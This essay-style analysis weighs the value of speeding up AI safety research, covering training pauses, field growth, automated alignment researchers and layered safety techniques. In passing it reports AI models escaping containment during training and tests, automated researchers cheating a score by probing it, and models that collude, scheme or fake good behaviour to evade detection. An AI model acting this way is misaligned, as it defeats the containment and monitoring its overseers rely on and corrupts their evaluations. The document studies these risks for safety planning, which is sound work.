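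OpenAI also decided not to restart the training run in which the incident happened. It planned a new run with more alignment measures, although the old one already penalised escapes of this kind. OpenAI's next model could therefore be delayed by more than eleven days. The deadline may move by less than that, since a competitor could reach the dangerous level first. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff earlier that month about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, but that agreement might be hard to reach. Anthropic had slowed down somewhat on its own. According to 北京商报, after escapes during tests of its models, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused inessential training.

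The clearest gain from the September pause was in containment. OpenAI knew which gap the model had used and could close it in days. But the August pause shows that containment work can also fall short. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety during that pause, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades it made after the attack on Hugging Face were insufficient. By November, OpenAI was training its models without an internet connection and could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. These are improvements, but they don't show that eleven days produced any progress on making a model that doesn't try to escape.

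For a longer pause, the rate of safety progress matters more than the length. Bostrom calculates how long to wait before launching superintelligence if safety work lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months when the risk falls by 10% a year, 2.6 years when it falls by 50%, and nine and a half months when it falls by 99%. The best wait is longest at the middle rate because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. These waits are short partly because Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die of other causes while the world waited. If only catastrophe risk counts, any wait that produces safety progress helps as long as it adds no other danger. The first month lowers the risk by 0.17 percentage points if safety work cuts it by 10%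 a year, 1.1 points at 50%, and 6.4 points at 99%.

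## How growth of the research field shrinks early speed-ups

Suppose a safety technique needs a fixed amount of research, and an extra group of people does as much work on it this year as the whole field now does in a month. The field is then a month ahead. But if the field later has twice as many researchers, it would have done that work in half a month, so the technique is ready only half a month sooner.

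Let *R(t)* be the field's yearly output at time *t*, growing by a fraction *g* each year, and suppose that everyone else works exactly as they would have done. If the technique will be ready in *T* years, the speed-up from a month of today's output is

$$1\text{ month} \times \frac{R(0)}{R(T)} = \frac{1\text{ month}}{(1+g)^T}$$

A small speed-up matters only if the technique would be ready close to the deadline, so *T* is also roughly the time left until the deadline. If the field grows 25% a year, a month gained today shrinks to about 16 days after three years and about three days after ten. With a shortfall density of 0.1 per year, gaining a full month raises the chance that the technique is ready on time by 0.83 percentage points, gaining 16 days raises it by 0.43, and gaining three days raises it by 0.09.

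The same amount of work done just before the deadline would save no more time, so this shrinkage is not a reason to wait. But anyone who says a project saved a month needs to specify whether they mean a month at today's pace or at the pace near the deadline.

Early researchers can take the easiest problems, but this doesn't make their work more valuable if other people would have solved those problems next. Those people now start on harder problems instead, so total progress is the same.

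The formula doesn't hold for research that people can't divide among themselves, such as the slow pieces in Soares's example. If one of those pieces starts a month earlier, it still finishes a month earlier, however large the field becomes.

### When early work attracts more work

Cotton-Barratt's first model of work on AI risk also assumes that everyone else carries on as before. He doesn't think this assumption is accurate, so he built a second model at the opposite extreme, in which past work drives all of the field's growth. In this model, if someone raises the total amount of work ever done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on than it would have been.

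In that model, a one-month speed-up does not shrink. A total that grows by 25% a year grows by about 1.9% a month, so an extra month of work today raises it by about 1.9% and puts it one month ahead. If the total is still 1.9% higher in three or ten years, it will still be one month ahead.

On the logarithmic curve, with *k* still at 0.13, the 1.9% adds 0.24 percentage points to the chance of success, whenever the deadline falls. If the extra work attracts no new researchers, its share of the total shrinks over time, and it adds 0.12 points if the deadline is in three years and 0.03 points if it is in ten years.

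Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between his two models. One way to represent the middle ground is to let the extra work attract further work at its own yearly rate *h*, while the field as a whole grows at *g*, partly for outside reasons such as news about AI. A month is then multiplied by ((1 + *h*)/(1 + *g*))<sup>*T*</sup>. With *g* at 25%, this gives:

| Growth that the extra work itself causes | Left of a month after 3 years | Left after 10 years |
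|---|---|---|
| None | 16 days | 3 days |
| 10% a year | 21 days | 8 days |
| 20% a year | 27 days | 20 days |
| 25% a year | 30 days | 30 days |

The rate *h* depends on what the early work leads other people to do. Almost none of the one-month speed-up remains if later researchers repeat the work because they never heard of it, or if they would have published the same thing within weeks, as with inoculation prompting. If they use the result but nobody joins the field because of it, the speed-up shrinks as in the first row. The most remains if the work convinces people that a problem is real, or turns a vague worry into questions that a newcomer can start on. Even then, a recruit from another safety topic adds nothing to the field as a whole.

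Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, may be an example of early work that others could join. In a classification of papers from the three main machine learning conferences, it overtook research on robustness to adversarial inputs in 2023 and accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019. Early work can apparently also attract money without attracting many conference papers. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers, accounts for only nine of the papers, but Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which it credits with pioneering control.

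Manifund (2026), a platform for funding projects, offers an example from its own grants. In August 2023, it provided $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research organisation that grew and eventually merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, more than a thousand times as much. But Manifund picked out this success while raising money. Coefficient Giving describes its grant as support for a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, so Resolution might have received most of that money even if Timaeus had never existed.

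### How fast the field is growing

AI safety organisations had about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 people in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work in September 2025, according to one count. The count covers organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool, with staff numbers estimated from each organisation's website. A curve fitted to data from 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21% a year in technical staff and 24% in technical organisations.

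The 21% is probably too low, because the count seems to use each organisation's present staff numbers for every year since it began, which makes the field look too large in its early years. The same author had estimated 300 technical staff and 400 people in total in 2022. From that starting point, technical staff grew by 26% a year and the total by 40%, though some of the increase may be due to a more thorough search.

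The count also misses many people. It leaves out academics who work on safety outside a dedicated organisation, as well as most Chinese groups. A researcher at one of the listed centres put its technical staff at about 18, where the count had 10. The AI companies seem to have few safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated their number and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

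The conference papers give a much faster growth rate. For the classification, a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. It found 9 safety papers in 2019. The number doubled from 370 in 2024 to 744 in 2025, and had already reached 999 in 2026 with one conference still to come. Some of this growth may be relabelling, since researchers who once described their work as reliability may now call it safety. But much of it comes from people the headcount misses. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text could be retrieved had a verified link to a tracked safety organisation or funder.

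Funding is growing faster still. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, based on public grant databases, job advertisements and private communications. Its figures add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both totals are rough because some money appears twice when one funder gives through another. The 2026 total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which hasn't published a list of its AI safety grants.

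Putting each of these rates into the formula, with no allowance for work that attracts more work, gives:

| Measure of growth | Yearly growth | Left of a month after 1 year | Left after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, fitted curve, 2010–2025 | 21% | 25 days | 17 days |
| Technical organisations, 2010–2025 | 24% | 25 days | 16 days |
| Technical staff, 2022–2025 | 26% | 24 days | 15 days |
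| All staff, 2022–2025 | 40% | 22 days | 11 days |
| Conference papers, 2024–2025 | 101% | 15 days | 4 days |
| Coefficient Giving's commitments, 2024–2025 | 109% | 15 days | 3 days |
| Thirteen funders, 2025 to expected 2026 | about 225% | 9 days | 1 day |

The funding rows probably exaggerate the growth of research. A commitment made in 2026 can pay for work until 2029, and some of the money goes on higher salaries and computing power. For research that mostly happens in dedicated safety organisations, the recent staff figures are the best guide. By those figures, a one-month speed-up shrinks to 11 to 15 days after three years. For a topic like interpretability, which any machine learning group can take up, the paper count may be more accurate. None of these measures includes AI labour, which could make output grow faster than the number of people.

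The growth figures don't show how much of the growth was caused by earlier safety work. Coefficient Giving attributes its own increase in funding mostly to outside events. The head of its AI safety grantmaking expects transformative AI sooner than before, largely because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, and the revenue of AI companies. That money would probably have come without the earlier safety work. Early research may have had more influence on where the money went, since a funder needs organisations and research agendas to fund.

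### Levelling off and the limits of mentoring

Growth this fast can't last. If safety papers kept doubling every year, the three conferences would accept about 760,000 of them in 2035, 62 times as many papers as they accepted on all subjects in 2025. If output instead doubled every year for three years and then stayed level, a month gained today would shrink to just under four days and then stop shrinking.

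Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that the field grows exponentially until the date when the world needs the solution, an assumption he calls probably unrealistic. If growth levels off before then, early work can still produce a full one-month speed-up. Suppose the field stops growing when it has recruited most of the people who are naturally interested. Extra early work that brings all of this recruitment forward by a month also makes the field reach its final size a month early, and the field stays a month ahead. The lead shrinks if the limit on the field's size keeps rising for outside reasons, such as larger budgets every year, because the field then does more work in each later month and the early work didn't contribute to that increase.

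At the moment, the tightest limit seems to be the number of people who can supervise others. In late 2025, MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described many talented junior researchers and too few senior ones to train them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision, even when they have money for more staff. These are impressions from organisations that MATS selected, and MATS has an interest in the subject.

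The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* reports that MATS, the largest programme of its kind, had 446 alumni by January 2026. A spring 2026 estimate is that all AI safety research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people working full-time in the field in the 2025 count.

The supply of mentors limits how fast the field can grow. If every senior researcher trains one more senior researcher every three years, their number doubles in that time, or grows 26% a year, however many people apply. If each trains two, their number triples, or grows 44% a year. A result that inspires another thousand students to apply would then add little to the field's output before a deadline three years away. Results that give junior people a clear research agenda they can follow without much help are more useful. MATS suggests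 that training people who can set such agendas may help the field more than training people to work on existing ones, although organisations mainly want to hire people for existing agendas.

More money relieves this only slowly, because organisations take time to grow. Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its impact is now staff time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) likewise predicts a shortage of talent rather than funding if full automation of AI research comes by the end of 2027.

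### The kinds of work that gain most from being early

If the speed-up from research done now shrinks as the field grows, some people might do better to work on growing the field. The philosopher Toby Ord argued for this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), when advanced AI seemed far away. He wanted the next decade to go mainly to building the movement and choosing its direction, with more of the research on specific risks coming later.

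Ord's case against early research is that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that the approach was wrong, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it far easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. This loss is partly separate from the growth of the field, because it makes an hour of early work less useful in itself.

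Three kinds of work avoid this problem. *Course-setting* means checking whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it. It does more good the earlier it happens, because more of the later work then goes in the right direction. *Self-improvement*, such as training or a better-run organisation, gives people longer to use what they gain when done early. *Growth* includes recruiting people who go on to recruit others. Ord suggested that an early hour of movement building could very well produce a hundred hours of later work, and that labour used for growth or for a better direction could be worth ten times as much as usual.

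Ord didn't derive these figures from data, and they apply to a deadline decades away. The expert surveys he used put a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, which was 25 to 35 years away at the time. If an hour of recruiting grows at 25% a year, it becomes about two hours in three years and takes almost 21 years to become a hundred. The one-tenth figure is also a poor fit for a near deadline, because researchers can now test their ideas on models much closer to the dangerous ones. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026, Ord agrees that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, though he still favours a balanced mix.

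He also allowed for early research that serves one of the other purposes: showing whether a risk is credible, making the subject respectable enough for academics to join, or giving a movement something definite to raise money for. Such research is close to Cotton-Barratt's second model, and a one-month speed-up in it lasts. Ord was less sure about research with serial depth, his term for having to go through many stages in order. Serial depth is a reason to start early, but the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

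Twelve years later, a moderator brought back the Global Priorities Project's forum copy of the essay and asked whether the community should have invested more in funding, general expertise and size. One reader thought the community had repeatedly drawn talent and resources away from projects that were good at growth, and now lacked the people and influence needed for big problems. Ord had warned that growing too quickly can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse, so a month gained by recruiting can be lost again.

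## Whether AI researchers will make today's human work redundant

In the last year before the deadline, AI systems may do more safety research than people have done in all the years before. Some people in AI safety therefore expect most of the research that matters to happen at *crunch time*, the last months or years before the deadline, and think that a month saved by human researchers now matters little. Gietelink Oldenziel (2025), in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, replies that how much the month matters depends on how human and AI work combine.

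In the *additive model*, human and AI research add up towards the same work requirement, so human work becomes negligible once AI systems produce enough. In the *multiplicative model*, people increasingly manage AI researchers, and progress depends on how well they direct the work and judge the results. Whatever people learn beforehand therefore makes all of the AI work more useful. The note suggests that understanding gained today could be worth ten times as much at crunch time, but it doesn't derive that figure.

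### The same numbers in both models

One formula can cover both models. Let *H* be the research people will have done when crunch time begins, and *A* the research AI systems will do during it, both in researcher-years. If people do a little extra work *h* beforehand, the total becomes

$$x = H + h + A\left(1+\frac{h}{H}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent *α* sets how much the AI work depends on earlier human work. If *α* is 0, the formula is the additive model. If *α* is 1, adding 1% to the human work makes the AI work 1% more productive, as in the multiplicative model. On the logarithmic curve, the extra work raises the chance of success by

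$$\text{gain} \approx k\,\frac{h}{H}\cdot\frac{H+\alpha A}{H+A}$$

Suppose the human field does 1,000 researcher-years of work per year, ignoring its growth, and will have done 5,000 when crunch time begins. Crunch time lasts a year, during which AI systems do another 95,000 researcher-years of work. One extra month of human work is 83 researcher-years. With *k* at 0.13, as before, it adds 0.011 percentage points in the additive model and 0.22 points in the multiplicative one. In the additive model, the technique is ready less than eight hours sooner, because the AI systems could do the same work in that time. In the multiplicative model, it is ready about six days sooner.

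The table gives the gain in percentage points for other amounts of AI work, and for an intermediate case where *α* is 0.3. All the numbers are illustrative.

| AI work at crunch time (researcher-years) | Additive (*α* = 0) | *α* = 0.3 | Multiplicative (*α* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 95,000 | 0.011 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 995,000 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Without any AI work, the month would also be worth 0.22 points. So human work keeps its value under the multiplicative model but loses nearly all of it under the additive one. But even a fairly weak dependence on human work limits the decline. With *α* at 0.3, the month never loses more than 70% of its value, however much work the AI systems do.

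The value of *α* probably differs between kinds of human work. A training method that AI systems could reinvent in an afternoon contributes only its own 83 researcher-years, while a good test of whether training methods work could improve everything the AI systems do.

### How much AI work fits in before the deadline

The estimate of 95,000 researcher-years depends on AI systems being able to spend a whole year on safety at that pace. The researcher Leo Gao argues that AI will probably speed up capability research at least as much as safety research. If safety is behind when AI takes over most of the research, it will stay behind.

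Suppose capability research is one year from the dangerous level at the human pace, and AI makes both safety and capability research 95 times as fast. The deadline then comes in less than four days, and the AI systems finish only 1,000 researcher-years of safety work before it. An extra month of human work is 83 researcher-years out of about 6,000, and adds 0.18 points even in the additive model. Human work becomes negligible only if AI speeds up safety research far more than capability research, or if someone holds capabilities back while AI systems work on safety.

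Capability progress has come largely from more computing power, so abundant AI labor might do more for a conceptual field like alignment. Companies could also put most of their AI researchers on safety. Gao doubts both, though without much confidence. Large numbers of AI engineers might get far more out of existing hardware, which would speed up capabilities too. Companies haven't given safety that kind of priority so far, and one careful company wouldn't be enough if its rivals' AI researchers kept working on capabilities.

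The public evidence that AI can speed up capabilities research is strong, and *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) collects much of it. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to make the training of a small language model run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Clark thinks there is a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. He argues that this might not require radical new ideas, because most AI progress comes from patient engineering.

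### Leaving safety for the endgame

Steven Byrnes uses the term *endgame safety* for safety work that people do just before, or even after, they start running AI that could get irreversibly out of control. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, he agrees that some of this work is unavoidable, since nobody can look for bugs in AGI source code before it exists. But he objects to the argument that effort should move from today's research to the endgame because researchers will know more by then.

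They will know more but have very little time, because a less careful developer may go ahead if they wait. Like Soares, Byrnes expects conceptual research to take years no matter how many people work on it, and counterintuitive ideas may take years more to win broad agreement. He compares this with plate tectonics, which he thinks could not win acceptance until some of its opponents died. Large software tools also take time to build and debug.

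AI systems that think faster than people might shorten the conceptual work and the debugging, but not the time it takes to persuade other people, unless those people are willing to accept the AI systems' conclusions without checking them. Some of his other points apply whether people or AI systems do the research. Researchers can see a failure clearly without knowing how to fix it, and a hasty fix for a deceptive system might only make it better at avoiding detection. They might also discover that the whole design is wrong only after it is too late to start again. Early safety results can still influence which design developers choose.

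Byrnes also rejects the idea of bringing the endgame forward so that this work can begin. He says that would be like having every safety researcher hibernate for some years. One commenter describes a case where an earlier endgame might still help. If three companies have the strongest models and one of them focuses on safety, perhaps a third of automated research goes to safety. Two years later, several less careful companies have caught up, and the share is down to an eighth. The commenter says this argument depends on several conditions, including that the AI systems can do useful alignment research and are safe enough to use for it.

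Even if people work out a safer way of building AI on paper before crunch time, it will still need theory, software and large training runs before it can replace the systems in use. With two years left, people would probably need AI help to do all that, so even a finished idea depends on the AI work. For the same reason, an unfinished research agenda can be useful. People can give it to AI systems as a description of what to work on, instead of relying entirely on the systems' own choice of problem. This effect is multiplicative, and it doesn't require the human researchers to come anywhere near a usable technique.

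### What automated alignment researchers have done so far

In 2025, AI systems mostly helped with parts of safety research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* lists interpreting other models' inner workings, monitoring their chains of thought and spotting misuse. It also lists Anthropic's agents for auditing new models, though these agents had many limitations. In 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which AI systems went through the whole cycle of proposing, testing and improving ideas.

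The first, in April, was on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of AI work and about $18,000.

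The human baseline is rather weak, since the two people were tuning known methods while the AI systems could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked. The results also carried over unevenly. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, but the runner-up made the programming results worse. One of the top methods, tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, improved results by half a point, which is within the noise. The team suspects it didn't adapt the method well enough, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the team tried only one idea. But the paper warns that the AI systems tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

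The AI systems cheated too. One found that it could work out the correct answers by changing a single prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted how the systems would cheat, but they caught and disqualified those entries.

The second experiment covered ten known failures, such as deception, flattery of users and giving in to jailbreaks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI researchers, running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that improved small models on several public benchmarks at once. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the models' general abilities. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

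For comparison, 28 human safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures. The AI researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans. But the humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the AI result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which also inflates it somewhat. For that reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading companies might have done better.

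These methods carried over better than the April ones. They worked on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up when an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through only a little alignment training. That version then scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the released model. This is impressive for 60 hours, but the score covers only the ten failures in the study, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

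### What the experiments imply about *α*

Chen and colleagues also roughly tested the multiplicative model. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the AI researchers choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. For problems with good benchmarks, then, *α* for one more human idea seems close to zero.

The AI researchers still relied on earlier human work. Both groups began by reading the same research literature, most of it written by people. On flattery, 98% of the methods built on one published technique. When the team removed the literature review from a run on that problem, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this was a single run. People also chose the ten failures, and without their benchmarks the AI researchers would have had nothing to optimise.

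In April, a very small amount of human direction helped the nine AI researchers. Each got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without these, they all settled on similar ideas, and their score fell from more than four times the human score to a bit less than three times. Detailed instructions made their results worse. This only weakly supports using the multiplicative model to argue for doing research now, because anyone can write nine vague suggestions in a few minutes at crunch time.

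In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The better AI model made an hour of human work more productive. The study did not test how much a more knowledgeable person would have added, which is what *α* measures, and the task was again one that a computer can score.

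### Research that a computer can't score

Much of safety research isn't like that. METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on hard-to-score tasks, so these late-2026 results may not hold at crunch time. But people designed the evaluations for the AI researchers in both of Anthropic's experiments, and Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

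Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why a large amount of research by AI systems could be harmful even if those systems aren't working against anyone. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a strong one. If people train AI systems on human approval, the remaining mistakes will be those people are least likely to notice. Later results expose such mistakes in most of science, but in alignment the later result could be a misaligned system that developers have already put to use.

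Adding up the evidence is also difficult, because papers by copies of the same AI system may share the same flaw. Suppose developers initially think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten reassuring papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption and are worthless, the probability is about 5%. Another hundred papers based on the same assumption would hardly change that.

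In the formula, *A* counts research that people can use correctly. If they can't tell good AI research from bad, *A* may be small even if AI systems write many papers, and acting on the bad ones could make matters worse. One reply to Gietelink Oldenziel describes a mild version of this problem with current language models. The commenter finds the models useful only for questions the commenter can almost answer already, because they usually give several convincing wrong answers before a right one.

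### Which human work to speed up

Commenters on that note disagree about what this means in practice. Someone who expects AI systems to work on a particular problem at crunch time could study the problem now, to supervise them well, or could work on *scalable oversight*, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. One commenter expects oversight to help more, because it would let developers use more powerful AI at the same risk, and on every problem at once. Another objects that nobody can measure that risk scientifically, so "the same risk" has no real meaning without the basic research. The first replies that a developer only needs to compare plans, for instance by asking whether the safety team is equally worried by both. That standard is workable for choosing between two plans, but any errors in the safety team's judgment will carry over into the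 comparison.

The same commenter would focus human effort before crunch time on three things: problems that people must solve before they can safely use AI for research; work that AI will struggle to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual questions; and vague problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones AI can work on.

Under the multiplicative model, these are sensible priorities, along with evaluation methods and precise specifications of what a safe system should do. Under the additive model, the better choices are techniques that developers can use directly and will need before AI systems do most of the research, such as monitoring and containment for the first automated researchers. A new way to reduce flattery on existing benchmarks looks like a poor choice under either model, since automated researchers can find one in hours.

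Work on establishing trust in AI systems is valuable in both the additive and multiplicative models. In the numerical example, AI systems do about 7,900 researcher-years of safety research in each month of crunch time. If developers would otherwise spend the first month unable to trust them with it, a method that establishes well-founded trust a month sooner raises the chance of success by about 1.1 percentage points in the additive model. That is a hundred times the gain from an extra month of ordinary human research in the same model, and five times the gain from such a month in the multiplicative model. According to Transformer, there is currently no public benchmark for whether an AI system is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and no agreement on what would be good enough.

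## When every technique is needed and when one is enough

The calculations so far cover one safety technique with one readiness date. Developers plan to combine several, so the value of getting one sooner depends on when the others are ready and how they work together.

Economists faced a similar problem with public goods, which benefit a whole community no matter who provides them. They traditionally assumed that the community gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other rules. Under the *weakest-link* rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the *best-shot* rule, it gets only the largest, as when many people try for a single prize and one success is enough for everybody.

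With readiness dates, the weakest link is the technique that comes last. If a plan needs all of its techniques, the latest date is the date of the whole plan, and if any one technique is enough, the earliest date is:

$$S_{\text{all needed}} = \max(S_1,\dots,S_n), \qquad S_{\text{one enough}} = \min(S_1,\dots,S_n)$$

Suppose a monitor will be ready in 2 years, a method of auditing models for hidden goals in 3 years, and a new training method in 5 years. If the plan needs all three, it will be ready in 5 years, and finishing the monitor sooner doesn't bring that date forward. Finishing the training method 30 months sooner brings it forward by only 24 months, because the auditing method still takes 3 years.

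If any one of the three is enough, the plan is ready when the monitor is, in year 2. Getting the training method 30 months sooner now gains nothing, because the monitor still comes first. Getting the audit 18 months sooner gains 6 months, because the first 12 only bring it level with the monitor.

### The share rule

When the dates are uncertain, each technique has some chance of being the one that sets the date. If technique *i* arrives sooner by a small amount *d*, the plan is ready *d* sooner if that technique sets the date, and no sooner otherwise. On average,

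$$\text{speed-up of the plan} = d \times P(\text{technique } i \text{ sets the date})$$

These probabilities, or shares, add up to 1. Speeding up every technique by a month therefore speeds up the plan by a month, whatever its structure. But if a plan needs six techniques and each is equally likely to come last, speeding up one of them by a month speeds up the plan by only five days on average.

With a deadline *D*, the question is which technique sets the date in the futures where the plan only just misses it. Let *F*<sub>j</sub>(*D*) be the chance that technique *j* is ready by the deadline, and *f*<sub>i</sub>(*D*) the probability density of technique *i*'s date there. If the dates are independent, the chance that the plan is in time rises by

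$$d\,f_i(D)\prod_{j\ne i}F_j(D) \;\text{ (all needed)}, \qquad d\,f_i(D)\prod_{j\ne i}\bigl[1-F_j(D)\bigr] \;\text{ (one enough)}$$

The speed-up helps only if technique *i* would otherwise have just missed the deadline. When every technique is needed, all the others must also be in time, and when one is enough, all the others must be late.

In this example, each of the three dates is equally likely to fall anywhere within two years of its estimate, and the deadline is three and a half years away. The table shows the gains from one month of speed-up, in percentage points.

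| Technique | All needed: plan ready sooner by | All needed: gain at the deadline | One enough: plan ready sooner by | One enough: gain at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor (year 2) | 0.6 days | 0.16 | 21 days | 0.68 |
| Audit (year 3) | 4 days | 0.23 | 8 days | 0.23 |
| Training method (year 5) | 26 days | 1.14 | 0.4 days | 0.10 |

When the plan needs all three techniques, the monitor has a 2% chance of arriving last, but it accounts for about 11% of the total gain at the deadline of three and a half years. This is because the plan can meet that deadline only if the training method arrives unusually early, and then one of the other two is more likely to arrive last.

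Progress on one technique makes the others more valuable when the plan needs all three, and less valuable when one is enough. If the monitor and the audit were certain to be ready in time, a month on the training method would be worth 2.1 points instead of 1.14 if all three were needed, and nothing if one were enough.

Hirshleifer found that, compared with the ordinary sum rule, communities underprovide a public good less under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule. With the latter, one technique is enough, so each funder can hope that somebody else's will succeed.

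Preventing misuse can require safeguards at every developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan, points out that if only one developer protects its models against misuse, an attacker can switch to another developer's less secure model.

### Layers that can fail together

Many safeguards are neither necessary nor sufficient, but each lowers the risk that the others leave. In OpenAI's September incident, for example, monitoring caught a model that isolation had failed to contain. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several independent, overlapping layers, an approach called *defence in depth*. It is also known as the Swiss cheese model, because every layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, but an accident happens only where the holes line up.

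How much protection comes from layering techniques depends heavily on whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, ten are no better than one, and a single technique that fails 1% of the time would be safer than all ten combined.

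A simple model covers the cases in between. With probability *c*, something defeats every technique at once, and otherwise each fails independently with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* techniques fail is then

$$c + (1-c)\,p^n$$

The table keeps each technique's own failure rate at 10% and compares no shared cause with one that has a 5% chance of occurring.

| Techniques in use | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, 5% shared cause |
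|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5% |

When the techniques share a cause of failure, adding a third of the same kind lowers the risk by only 0.25 percentage points. A third technique that is immune to the shared cause but fails 10% of the time for other reasons would lower it by 4.7 points. Even if the immune technique failed half the time, it would lower the risk by 2.6 points, about ten times as much as the similar but more reliable technique.

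If catastrophe occurs when every layer fails, these reductions are values of *r* in the shortfall formula. So when two techniques are equally close to the deadline, a month on the reliable, immune one is worth 19 times as much as a month on the similar one. Dung and Mai similarly conclude, without using numbers, that research should often favour techniques that fail under different conditions, even if they fail more often.

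They also compared seven alignment techniques to see how far they share seven possible causes of failure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same method with AI feedback, and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor have almost all of these causes in common. All three fit into the way companies already train models and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. A model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour could defeat all three.

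Two other techniques complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems point out each other's errors to a human judge. This could expose a deceptive model, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. It isn't vulnerable to collusion, but a model that becomes deceptive early might evade it.

Neither rules out a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. Every technique in the analysis has this weakness except a proposed AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Dung and Mai expect that AI to be so much less capable that companies would have strong incentives to use something else.

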